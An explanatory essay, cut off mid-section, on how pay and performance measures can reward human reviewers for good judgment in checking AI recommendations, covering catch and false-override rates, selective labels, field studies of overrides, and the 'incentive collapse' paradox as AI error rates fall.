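# Can pay and performance measures reward good human judgment instead of compliance with AI recommendations?

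## What a reviewer of AI recommendations does, and what an employer can see

Many organisations now have a person review an artificial intelligence (AI) system's recommendations before making decisions. The system examines a case and recommends an answer, which the reviewer either accepts or overrides by making a different final decision. Banks can use this arrangement for loan applications, hospitals for reading scans, and insurers for settling claims. The reviewer is there because the AI is sometimes wrong, so the arrangement is worth paying for only if the reviewer notices the AI's mistakes.

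Noticing a wrong recommendation takes effort. The employer has a good deal of influence over whether the reviewer makes that effort, because pay, targets, appraisals and promotions make some ways of doing the job more comfortable than others. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such rewards, was developed long before these AI systems, but most of its terms still apply.

### A claims desk

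Health insurance is one example. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from an American health policy research organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 US states. Of those that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning, for tasks that included deciding in advance whether a plan covers a treatment. Some states require human involvement. In Illinois, for example, only a "clinical peer" may refuse a claim as medically unnecessary.

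When a hospital bills such an insurer for a knee scan, the AI compares the bill with the policy and past claims, then recommends paying or denying it. The reviewer can click "accept" within seconds, or can first open the patient's record, read the policy terms, and perhaps telephone the clinic. In what follows, "effort" means this work of checking, which takes time and which the employer mostly doesn't see. "Deference" means accepting the recommendation without checking. The insurer's log contains the same entry whether the reviewer deferred or read the whole file and concluded that the AI was right.

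### Four possible results

The AI's recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) names the four combinations, and those names appear here in quotation marks.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Right decision ("correct adherence") | Wrong decision ("detrimental adherence") |
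| **Reviewer overrides** | Wrong decision ("detrimental overriding") | Right decision ("corrective overriding") |

The bottom right cell applies only when there are two possible answers, such as pay or deny. If there are more, a reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation and replace it with another wrong answer.

Overall accuracy adds up the two cells with right decisions, so it doesn't show how the reviewer reached them. Mishra and colleagues point out that accuracy can rise because people accept good advice more often or because they have become better at telling good advice from bad. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that assessed both photographs and written specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the display revealed that the assessments agreed, participants followed the AI more but became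 no better at spotting its errors.

A reviewer therefore needs two scores. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of the AI's correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. The catch rate is not enough on its own, because someone who overrides everything has a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's use of AI at work, says that both must be measured together.

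*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, whatever the reason. For setting pay, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as accepting a recommendation when the reviewer's own judgment would have been better. Even a diligent reviewer with the full file cannot detect some errors, and docking their pay for missing those errors teaches them nothing.

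### What the employer can see, and when

The employer (whoever sets the reviewer's pay and performance measures) gets some information at once and for free. The software records each recommendation and decision, so the employer can compute the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two match. It also records how many cases each reviewer closed and how long each file stayed open, though a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. The employer therefore knows a case's row in the table immediately, but learns its column, whether the AI was right, later or never.

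An employer can sometimes learn of a wrong decision from the person it affected. A patient whose insurer wrongly denies a claim, for example, can appeal. But few do, judging by KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers plans on HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace for individual insurance. Insurers there denied about 85 million in-network claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of the appeals. An insurer that relied on appeals to find its wrong denials would see only that small share, which is hardly a random sample. The figures don't show how many of the other denials were wrong.

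Wrong payments draw even fewer complaints, because neither the patient nor the clinic has much reason to object when the insurer pays a bill it did not owe.

Other fields have a more severe version of the problem, which statisticians call selective labels, where the outcome appears only under one of the possible decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, an employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. A loan officer who overrides an AI and refuses a loan may have prevented a default or turned away a good customer, and the bank won't find out which.

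The employer can also pay a second expert to work out the answer from scratch. This costs about as much as a careful first review, so it makes sense only for a sample of cases or for the most expensive ones. The expert's answer can still be disputed, because some questions, such as medical necessity, are partly a matter of judgment.

### Hidden effort and private information

Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. They call the problem between them moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with full cover may take less care. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's economics prize, explains that the problem arises only when the parties' interests differ and one party cannot fully observe what the other does. If reviewers always acted in both parties' interest, or if the employer could see every skipped check,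 there would be little to solve.

The conflict of interests can arise without bad character. It is enough that effort is productive for the principal and unpleasant for the agent, as Holmström (1979) assumes in the article that gave the theory much of its modern form. In the version in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the agent chooses an effort level e that the principal cannot see. Effort and luck together produce a result x. The principal pays s(x), which can depend on the result but not on the effort. The agent's satisfaction is u(s(x)) − c(e), the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, and the agent picks the e that makes this largest on average. Holmström adds that effort is costly "at least beyond some base level", which matters at a claims desk because some people will do a fair amount of checking out of professional pride.

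Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, apply this model to a person working with an AI that is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, where 0 means submitting the AI's answer unchanged. The reviewer catches and corrects an AI error with probability q(e), which rises with effort, so the final answer is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The model assumes that reviewers never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

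In Holmström's basic model, both sides know the same things when they sign the contract, and only effort is hidden. A claims reviewer often also has private information, meaning facts about the case that the AI lacks. The clinic may have explained an odd billing code over the telephone, or a letter in the file may never have reached the system. Private information is one of the best reasons to have a reviewer, but it also makes the reviewer harder to judge, because an override based on a telephone call looks the same in the data as a careless one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how the difficulties compound when a judge decides partly on unrecorded information and the decision also determines which outcomes anyone observes. Without further assumptions, a statistician comparing the judge with an algorithm can then generally only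 narrow the answer to a range.

### Ways to tie pay to performance

Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2009), in *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality*, count a job as performance pay if it includes bonuses, commissions or piece rates. For a reviewer the relevant forms are these, along with some that never appear on a payslip as such:

- A piece rate pays a fixed sum per case closed. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a click takes one, clicking earns ten times as much an hour. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) states the general rule that a piece rate gives workers no reason to attend to quality unless the firm measures and pays for quality too.
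- A bonus pays extra for reaching some standard, such as a share of correct decisions in an audited sample.
- A penalty takes money away after a mistake. Its size has a limit, because pay cannot fall below some floor (economists call this limited liability) and few reviewers could cover the cost of a wrongly denied operation.
- An appraisal is a manager's overall rating, which can take in things that no formula captures, including how well the reviewer explained an override.
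- Promotion rewards a reputation built up over years. The wish to look able to those who decide on future pay and posts goes by the name of career concerns, and it can drive behaviour even where this year's salary is fixed.

A fixed salary with no performance element is also a serious option. One standard result in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account is that pay should depend less on performance when effort is harder to observe, because performance pay would then mostly expose the worker to the risk of bad luck. Another is that a flat salary can give a better balance in jobs with several tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creativity, which is harder to test. In claims review, speed and agreement with the AI are comparable to test scores. A flat salary removes the reward for pursuing them, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to open the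 file.

### One thousand claims

Suppose the AI's recommendations are wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims. One reviewer checks every claim, catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct recommendations. Another accepts every recommendation.

| | Reviewer who checks | Reviewer who copies |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, accepted | 931 | 950 |
| AI right, overridden | 19 | 0 |
| AI wrong, accepted | 10 | 50 |
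| AI wrong, overridden | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 29 | 50 |
| Correct final decisions | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Agreement rate | 94.1% | 100% |

The checker makes 42% fewer mistakes than the copier, which is a large improvement for the patients concerned, but on a performance report the difference is 97.1% accuracy against 95.0%. Without the 19 false overrides, the checker would reach 99.0%, the figure given by Yin and colleagues' formula. The employer could calculate these percentages only if it knew the right answer to all 1,000 claims. If it instead pays an expert to redo 100 randomly chosen claims from each reviewer, the expert will find, on average, about three mistakes by the checker and five by the copier. In about 28% of such audits, however, the copier will score as well as the checker or better by chance.

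The agreement rate costs nothing to collect and has no sampling error, but it ranks the two reviewers in the wrong order. It is also a poor guide to quality in general. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of accuracy that a given level of agreement allows. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the final decisions could be correct, depending on which recommendations the person rejects. At the claims desk, an agreement rate of 94.1% is likewise consistent with any accuracy from 89.1%, if all 59 overrides reject correct recommendations, to 99.1%, if they include all 50 of the AI's errors. The agreement rate determines accuracy only when the reviewer accepts every recommendation, and accuracy then equals the AI's own.

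Under the informativeness principle in Holmström's lecture, an extra signal improves a contract only if it adds information about what the agent did. The likelihood ratio measures that information. It is the probability of an observation if the agent worked hard, divided by its probability if the agent did not. Pay should be higher when the ratio is above 1 and lower when it is below 1. Here, the ratio for a correct final decision is 0.971 / 0.950, or 1.02, which is almost no evidence of checking. For a wrong decision it is 0.029 / 0.050, or 0.58, which is moderate evidence of copying. For agreement with the AI it is 0.94, so each acceptance is very faint evidence of copying, and a bonus for agreement raises pay for an observation that should lower it.

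The example does not justify paying for overrides, because a reviewer could earn the money by overriding at random without opening a file. An override looks like proof of work in the example because the copier never produces one, but the ratios apply only to the two behaviours described there, and a new payment can encourage a third. An override that turns out to be right is much better evidence, but the employer has to know the right answer to recognise one.

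Copying is also not always the worse choice for the organisation. The checker went through 1,000 files to avoid 21 mistakes, or about 48 files for each mistake. If the harm a wrong decision does to the insurer and its patients is smaller than the expense of 48 checks, the insurer would do better to accept the AI's answers and spend the reviewer's time elsewhere. That may well be true for a disputed charge of a few dollars, but it is hard to believe for a refused cancer treatment.

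An employer sees every recommendation and decision, but it learns the right answer in only some cases and cannot see how much effort the reviewer makes. Can it choose pay and performance measures under which a reviewer does best by checking when a check is worth the effort, overriding the AI when that improves the decision, and otherwise accepting its recommendation?

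## When overriding the AI is good judgment

To reward good judgment, an employer first needs to define it. A workable definition is making the best decision possible given what the reviewer knew about the case or could easily have found out.

The word "cheaply" is there because checking has a cost. Suppose a telephone call to a clinic takes $8 of the reviewer's time, and a wrong decision on the claim would do $1,000 of harm. If the call has a 2% chance of exposing an error, it is worth $20 and the reviewer should make it. If the chance is 0.5%, the call is worth only $5 and the reviewer should accept the recommendation. Deferring to the AI can therefore be good judgment, and so can making a call that finds nothing wrong, as 98% of calls would in the first case.

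The definition doesn't depend on how the case turned out. A reviewer who refuses a bill on a hunch, without opening the file, may later learn that the clinic forged it. The refusal was correct but still showed poor judgment, because the same habit will lead to refusing honest bills. A careful reviewer can also use good judgment and still pay a forged bill that no affordable check could have exposed. An employer can't separate luck from skill in a single case, though over several hundred cases luck mostly averages out.

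Good judgment also means assessing whether each particular recommendation is wrong, which is different from overriding often or having a low opinion of machines. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two opposite habits. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow it despite available information that it is wrong. People with either habit act on their general attitude to the tool instead of assessing the recommendation.

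The best reason to override the AI is usually information the AI didn't have. If the reviewer reads the same documents as the AI and reaches the same conclusion, their agreement is less reassuring than it seems, since one misleading document could have fooled both. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this shared evidence information overlap, and models people who overlook it and treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information.

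### The break-even point

Even a reviewer who is good at spotting errors can make decisions worse overall if the AI makes few enough of them. Let p be the AI error rate, q the reviewer's catch rate and f the false-override rate, and take a question with two possible answers. If the reviewer accepts everything, the share of wrong final decisions is p. If the reviewer checks everything, it is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f

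The first term is the AI's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils. Checking reduces mistakes only if pq is greater than (1 − p)f, so that the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p > f / (q + f)

The reviewer in the earlier claims example caught 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturned 2% of its correct recommendations. That reviewer's break-even point is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims as the AI improves.

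| AI error rate | Mistakes if the reviewer accepts everything | Mistakes if the reviewer checks everything | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 38 | 82% |
| 5% | 50 | 29 | 68% |
| 2.4% | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 22 | 29% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. But when the AI's error rate is 1%, the reviewer has only 10 errors to catch and 990 correct recommendations that could be wrongly overridden, so the number of mistakes rises from 10 to about 22 after review. An employer that installs a better AI will see the same person's overrides get worse, and might wrongly conclude that the person has become careless.

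A reviewer can adapt by overriding only on clear evidence. Such a reviewer might catch just half of the AI's errors (q) but overturn only one in 1,000 correct recommendations (f). At the 1% error rate, that reduces mistakes from 10 to 6 per 1,000 recommendations, and the reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 0.2%. The ratio of f to q matters more than the catch rate.

Some mistakes often do more harm than others, but this arithmetic weights them all equally. If leaving an AI error in place does k times as much harm as a false override, the break-even point becomes f / (kq + f), which for k = 10 is 0.25% for the reviewer in the table. In a single case, the reviewer should override once the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds 1 / (1 + k). For example, if the AI refuses a cancer treatment, and a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as an unnecessary payment, the reviewer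 should approve the treatment whenever the refusal has more than a 9% chance of being wrong. Most of those overrides could be mistaken, and a reviewer who was deciding well would then lose points on a simple accuracy score.

In every version, the benefit also has to cover the reviewer's time.

### Overrides that made things worse

Real reviewers often fall on the wrong side of the break-even point. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test to fill low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The test was informative, since workers stayed about 25% longer after a location introduced it. Longer stays matter in these jobs because half of the people who leave do so within 99 days.

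Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while one the test rated higher went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that applicant pool. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, people hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have had hires who stayed longer.

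This was not an experiment, and the data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for higher productivity, but in the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, exceptions brought no measurable gain.

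Experiments in retail have also found that overrides do harm on average. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool cut profitability by 5.77% at a seller of car parts.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the researchers work. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country. Category managers, who know a narrow field such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower the price further. Before the first experiment, the researchers used the company's forecasts to estimate how each proposed change would affect the profit margin. They included only the half of the changes with the worse estimates, covering about 33,000 products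 in 12 countries, and for 15 days they blocked a random selection without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. That percentage is so large partly because the starting profit was small. In one half of the sample, items were losing money on average at the managers' prices.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every human change in the treatment group. This time there was no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking reduced profit where the forecast had rated the managers' changes above the median. It appeared to raise profit where the rating was below the median, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Zalando could therefore predict, at least roughly and before any sales, which overrides were worth keeping.

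Employers without such a forecast can limit the number of overrides instead. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company to one of three rules for changing an AI's restocking decisions. Some could make no overrides, some could override freely, and some could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. The limit of two cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers saved their overrides for products where they had better reasons. In terms of the formula, the limit lowered f by more than it lowered q.

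Some harmful overrides happen because employees pursue a different goal from their employer's. In 2010, after a pilot raised sale revenue by nearly 6%, the fashion retailer Zara gave all its managers a system that recommended clearance-sale prices. But managers accepted only 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and about 46% in franchise countries, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*. They often cut prices when the system recommended no change. For years they had worked from reports on how fast stock was running out, aiming to clear 90% of it, and the new system's screens were modelled on those reports. But the system was maximising revenue, which sometimes means leaving clothes unsold.

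Zara first added its revenue measure to the screen, which had little effect. A year later it also displayed the previous year's figure, which gave managers something to beat. After both changes, acceptance of the algorithm's recommendations among franchise managers was 9.6 percentage points higher than before. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that overall revenue rose too. The managers had been exercising judgment about the wrong quantity, and the company corrected much of this without changing the algorithm or anyone's pay.

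Pressure from other people can have a similar effect. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, four accounting researchers describe their study of a car-parts retailer whose managers overrode a stocking model in about 48% of decisions. Roughly four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were unwarranted. Some stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with cash and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model equally often for independent and company stores, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores removed a product the model recommended stocking, compared with 7% for company stores. These removals were worse decisions because the product would often have sold.

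### Overrides that helped

The same managers did better with new parts and with parts whose demand was volatile. The model was trained on past sales, which offered little information about these parts, and the managers anticipated changes in demand that it did not predict. Similarly, merchants in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment raised profitability for products in their growth stage but lowered it for mature and declining ones. At the vending-machine company, gains from rationed overrides were also largest for growth-stage products and for experienced workers.

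Reviewers can also catch faults in the AI's data. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives its child-protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call, to help them decide whether to send an investigator. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a glitch fed it wrong inputs, such as zeros for parts of a family's history, so some calls displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent investigators for almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, and for around 30% of the rest. What happened after the investigations supported the staff's decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

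The staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They had two advantages that many reviewers lack: they could still look at the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the tool already in place would do as well.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 children at another child-protection agency. Small teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult an algorithm's score. The score used past welfare records to predict the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. It did not take into account the current allegation, which the teams could see. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children for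 whom the score was available.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or sending more investigators to the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew attention to family structure and recent changes, and nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. When teams with the tool declined to investigate children with the maximum score, those children later suffered only slightly more harm than the comparison group's average. When teams without the tool declined to investigate such children, the later harm was far above that average. Grimon and Mills also estimated what the algorithm would have achieved alone, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the tool did at least as well, though the trial was too small to establish that they did better.

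In lending, too, most of the benefit came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Those officers didn't override the algorithm much more often, but their overrides improved because they could spot cases where its reasons contradicted each other. Lu adds that disagreeing with the algorithm too much made decisions worse. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used "soft information", which is hard to turn into data. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's.

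Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patient did. Whether an override adds or rejects a diagnosis can also matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Follow-up scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported than when they dismissed one that it had.

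### The case for rewarding compliance

An employer could respond to these results by paying reviewers simply for accepting the AI's recommendations, and there are good reasons to do so. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. As AI error rates fall, more reviewers drop below their break-even point. Compliance is also easy to measure, and it prevents overrides driven by prejudice or bad moods.

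Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who made pretrial release decisions in a large American city. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. By law, their only aim was to release most people while avoiding misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. For nearly 70% of the judges, their overrides were no better than random.

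The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is the main weakness of a general reward for compliance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. A bonus for agreement would pay both groups the same and push the best judges down towards the algorithm's level. An employer that can identify the better judges would do better to restrict only the others' discretion.

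The average result also depends on the setting. In a randomised trial of another pretrial risk tool, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) found that replacing the judge with the tool's score, or with a large language model, would have made cash bail decisions less accurate.

An AI's error rate can also change, for example from 1% of claims to 10% after a software fault or a change in billing rules. The reviewer in the table would then reduce 100 mistakes to 38, but only if that reviewer were still checking. Staff who had spent two years earning a bonus for agreeing with the AI would probably let most of the errors through, and the employer would lose one of its few ways of noticing the fault. Some errors, such as the refused cancer treatment, can also be harmful enough to justify review even when they are very rare.

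Rewarding compliance is still reasonable where the AI is very accurate, its errors do little harm and reviewers have no information that it lacks. But in those cases an employer has little reason to pay for a reviewer unless the law requires one. A reward for compliance makes most sense as a temporary measure, or for reviewers whose overrides have a poor record. To identify those reviewers, the employer needs to know how their past overrides turned out.

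### Judging an override without seeing the alternative

That record is hard to establish because the decision itself determines which outcomes people can observe, a problem called selective labels. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Economists call the unseen outcome the counterfactual.

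De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show mathematically how even a conscientious person can fail to learn whether a machine's judgment is better than their own. In their model, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy, and finds out whether the machine was right only if a biopsy is performed. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, the doctor's opinion of the machine therefore stays the same. Under some conditions, the doctor never works out whether the machine is better, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it. Under others, the doctor may become wrongly convinced that the machine is better.

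*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, ESMT Berlin's account of the work, points out that the doctor in this model is already trying to make the best choice for each patient, so persistent overrides need not come from stubbornness. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't supply the missing results.

The employer faces the same gap when it tries to score reviewers. Angelova and colleagues calculated what the bail records could show without any assumptions about the defendants whom judges had detained. Depending on how many of those defendants would have misbehaved, from none to all, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

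The researchers narrowed this range by using how the court assigned cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and each judge saw a similar mix. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show how defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained behave when released. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if a court released every defendant below a given risk score. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilled merely for releasing fewer people.

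Hoffman and colleagues got around the problem by studying applicants who were passed over but got the job later, and Zalando did so by blocking overrides at random. A claims department could borrow either method of randomisation, by assigning claims to reviewers at random or by letting the AI's recommendation stand in a random sample of low-stakes disagreements. It would need many cases, because a reviewer who overrides 2% of recommendations would produce only about 12 overrides in 610 cases, the approximate average per judge in the bail study.

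## Why paying for correct answers fails as the AI improves

Paying a reviewer a fixed sum for each correct final decision works less and less well as the AI improves. The scheme is attractive because it doesn't reward agreeing or overriding as such, and it leaves the reviewer to judge when a check is worthwhile. But its effect would weaken even if the employer could get around selective labels and small samples, and learned the right answer to every case soon after the reviewer decided it.

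Checking an AI recommendation takes effort that the employer can't see, and it improves the final decision only if the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who effortlessly copies every answer still collects 99.9% of the bonuses. The employer can raise the bonus until checking is worthwhile even though errors are rare, but it will then also pay that larger bonus in the other 999 cases, where the AI was already right.

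Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, called this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 paper. Yin and colleagues extended the result to a wider range of payment rules and called the problem "incentive collapse".

### The price of catching half the errors

The size of the problem is easiest to see in a simple version of Yin and colleagues' model. Let the reviewer's effort e equal the catch rate, so that e = 0.5 means catching half of the AI's errors, and let effort cost the reviewer e²/2 dollars per case. The easy errors are then cheap to find and the last few are expensive. If the employer pays R dollars for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, the reviewer's average gain per case is

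R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and raises the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer does best by choosing e = pR. To get half the errors caught, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer needed | Average pay per case, reviewer who catches half | Average pay per case, reviewer who copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 |
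| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

In every row, the effort of checking costs the reviewer 12.5 cents per case, and checking earns the reviewer 25 cents more than copying. Everything else the employer pays rewards the AI's accuracy.

This can make a better AI more expensive to use. Suppose that a wrong decision costs the employer $1,000, and that a reviewer at full effort (e = 1) catches every error. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, full effort requires R = $10. No errors remain, so each case costs the employer $10. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, full effort requires R = $50, but the errors would cost only $20 a case if nobody checked. Partial checking also costs more than it saves. The employer's cheapest option is therefore to stop paying for checks and accept the errors, which doubles its cost per case from $10 to $20. Switching to the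 new AI would save money only if its error rate were below 1%.

According to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative on Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational firm might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it. It might do so even where a person and an AI together would give the best results.

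The idea of preferring a worse AI predates the paradox. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied who should have the final say when workers have to make an effort to gather information. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), they concluded that a firm may hold back investment in the AI's reliability so that workers keep looking for what the AI doesn't know. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that more AI assistance can lower productivity when workers choose their own effort, for instance if the assistance affects how their skills develop.

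In the example above, though, the employer does better with the worse AI only because a diligent reviewer catches every error. If the best reviewer missed a fifth of the errors, the AI with a 10% error rate would leave $20 of harm per case on top of the reviewer's pay, and the employer should switch to the one with a 2% error rate. The model also leaves out false overrides, which make the better AI more attractive. False overrides are why the claims reviewer in the earlier table did worse than a copier once the AI's error rate fell to 1%. Paying for correct answers would push that reviewer towards copying, which would be the right result in that case.

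### More elaborate payment rules

An employer could also try a bonus that rises steeply near perfect accuracy, or random spot checks. Yin and colleagues prove two results about such schemes. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, average pay per case must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Spot checks on ordinary cases don't help, because an employer that checks one answer in ten has to pay ten times as much for each correct answer it checks.

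Their other theorem covers any accuracy-based rule under which more correct answers never reduce pay, including thresholds and bonuses for agreeing with other independent reviewers. Under such a rule, average pay for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk must be at least a constant times log(1/p). This also grows without limit as the AI improves, but much more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and log(1/p) only threefold.

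The logarithm arises because the reviewer can affect accuracy very little when p is small. To make effort worthwhile, the reward per unit of extra accuracy must be at least C/(1 − x) when accuracy is x, so an extra tenth of a percentage point must pay ten times as much at 99% accuracy as at 90%. Adding up these minimum rewards from zero accuracy to x gives C log(1/(1 − x)), which grows without limit as x approaches 100%.

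This proof requires a single payment rule to work at every possible error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can avoid the bound by choosing a rule for that rate and judging cases in large batches. At an error rate of 1%, it could pay $82 for each batch of 100 cases with no mistakes, and nothing for any other batch. A reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors has a 61% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 37% for one who copies the AI, and catching half is also the reviewer's most profitable choice. The employer pays an average of about 50 cents per case instead of $49.75. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about $824 for a batch of 1,000 cases would have the same effect at the same cost per case.

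In theory, then, the collapse is less inevitable than the theorem suggests. Paying by the batch works because it stops a reviewer who copies the AI from collecting nearly all of the money. But the employer needs the right answer to all 100 cases in a batch, and getting those answers could cost more than the reviewer does. The employer could check only one batch in ten and pay $820 if it has no mistakes, but a reviewer who did exactly what the employer wanted would then earn a bonus on only about 6% of batches. A reviewer who realises they have missed a mistake also has no reason to check the rest of the batch.

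### Fines for missed errors

Both theorems assume that pay can't fall below zero, which is a form of limited liability. Without that limit, the employer could fix the problem with a fine.

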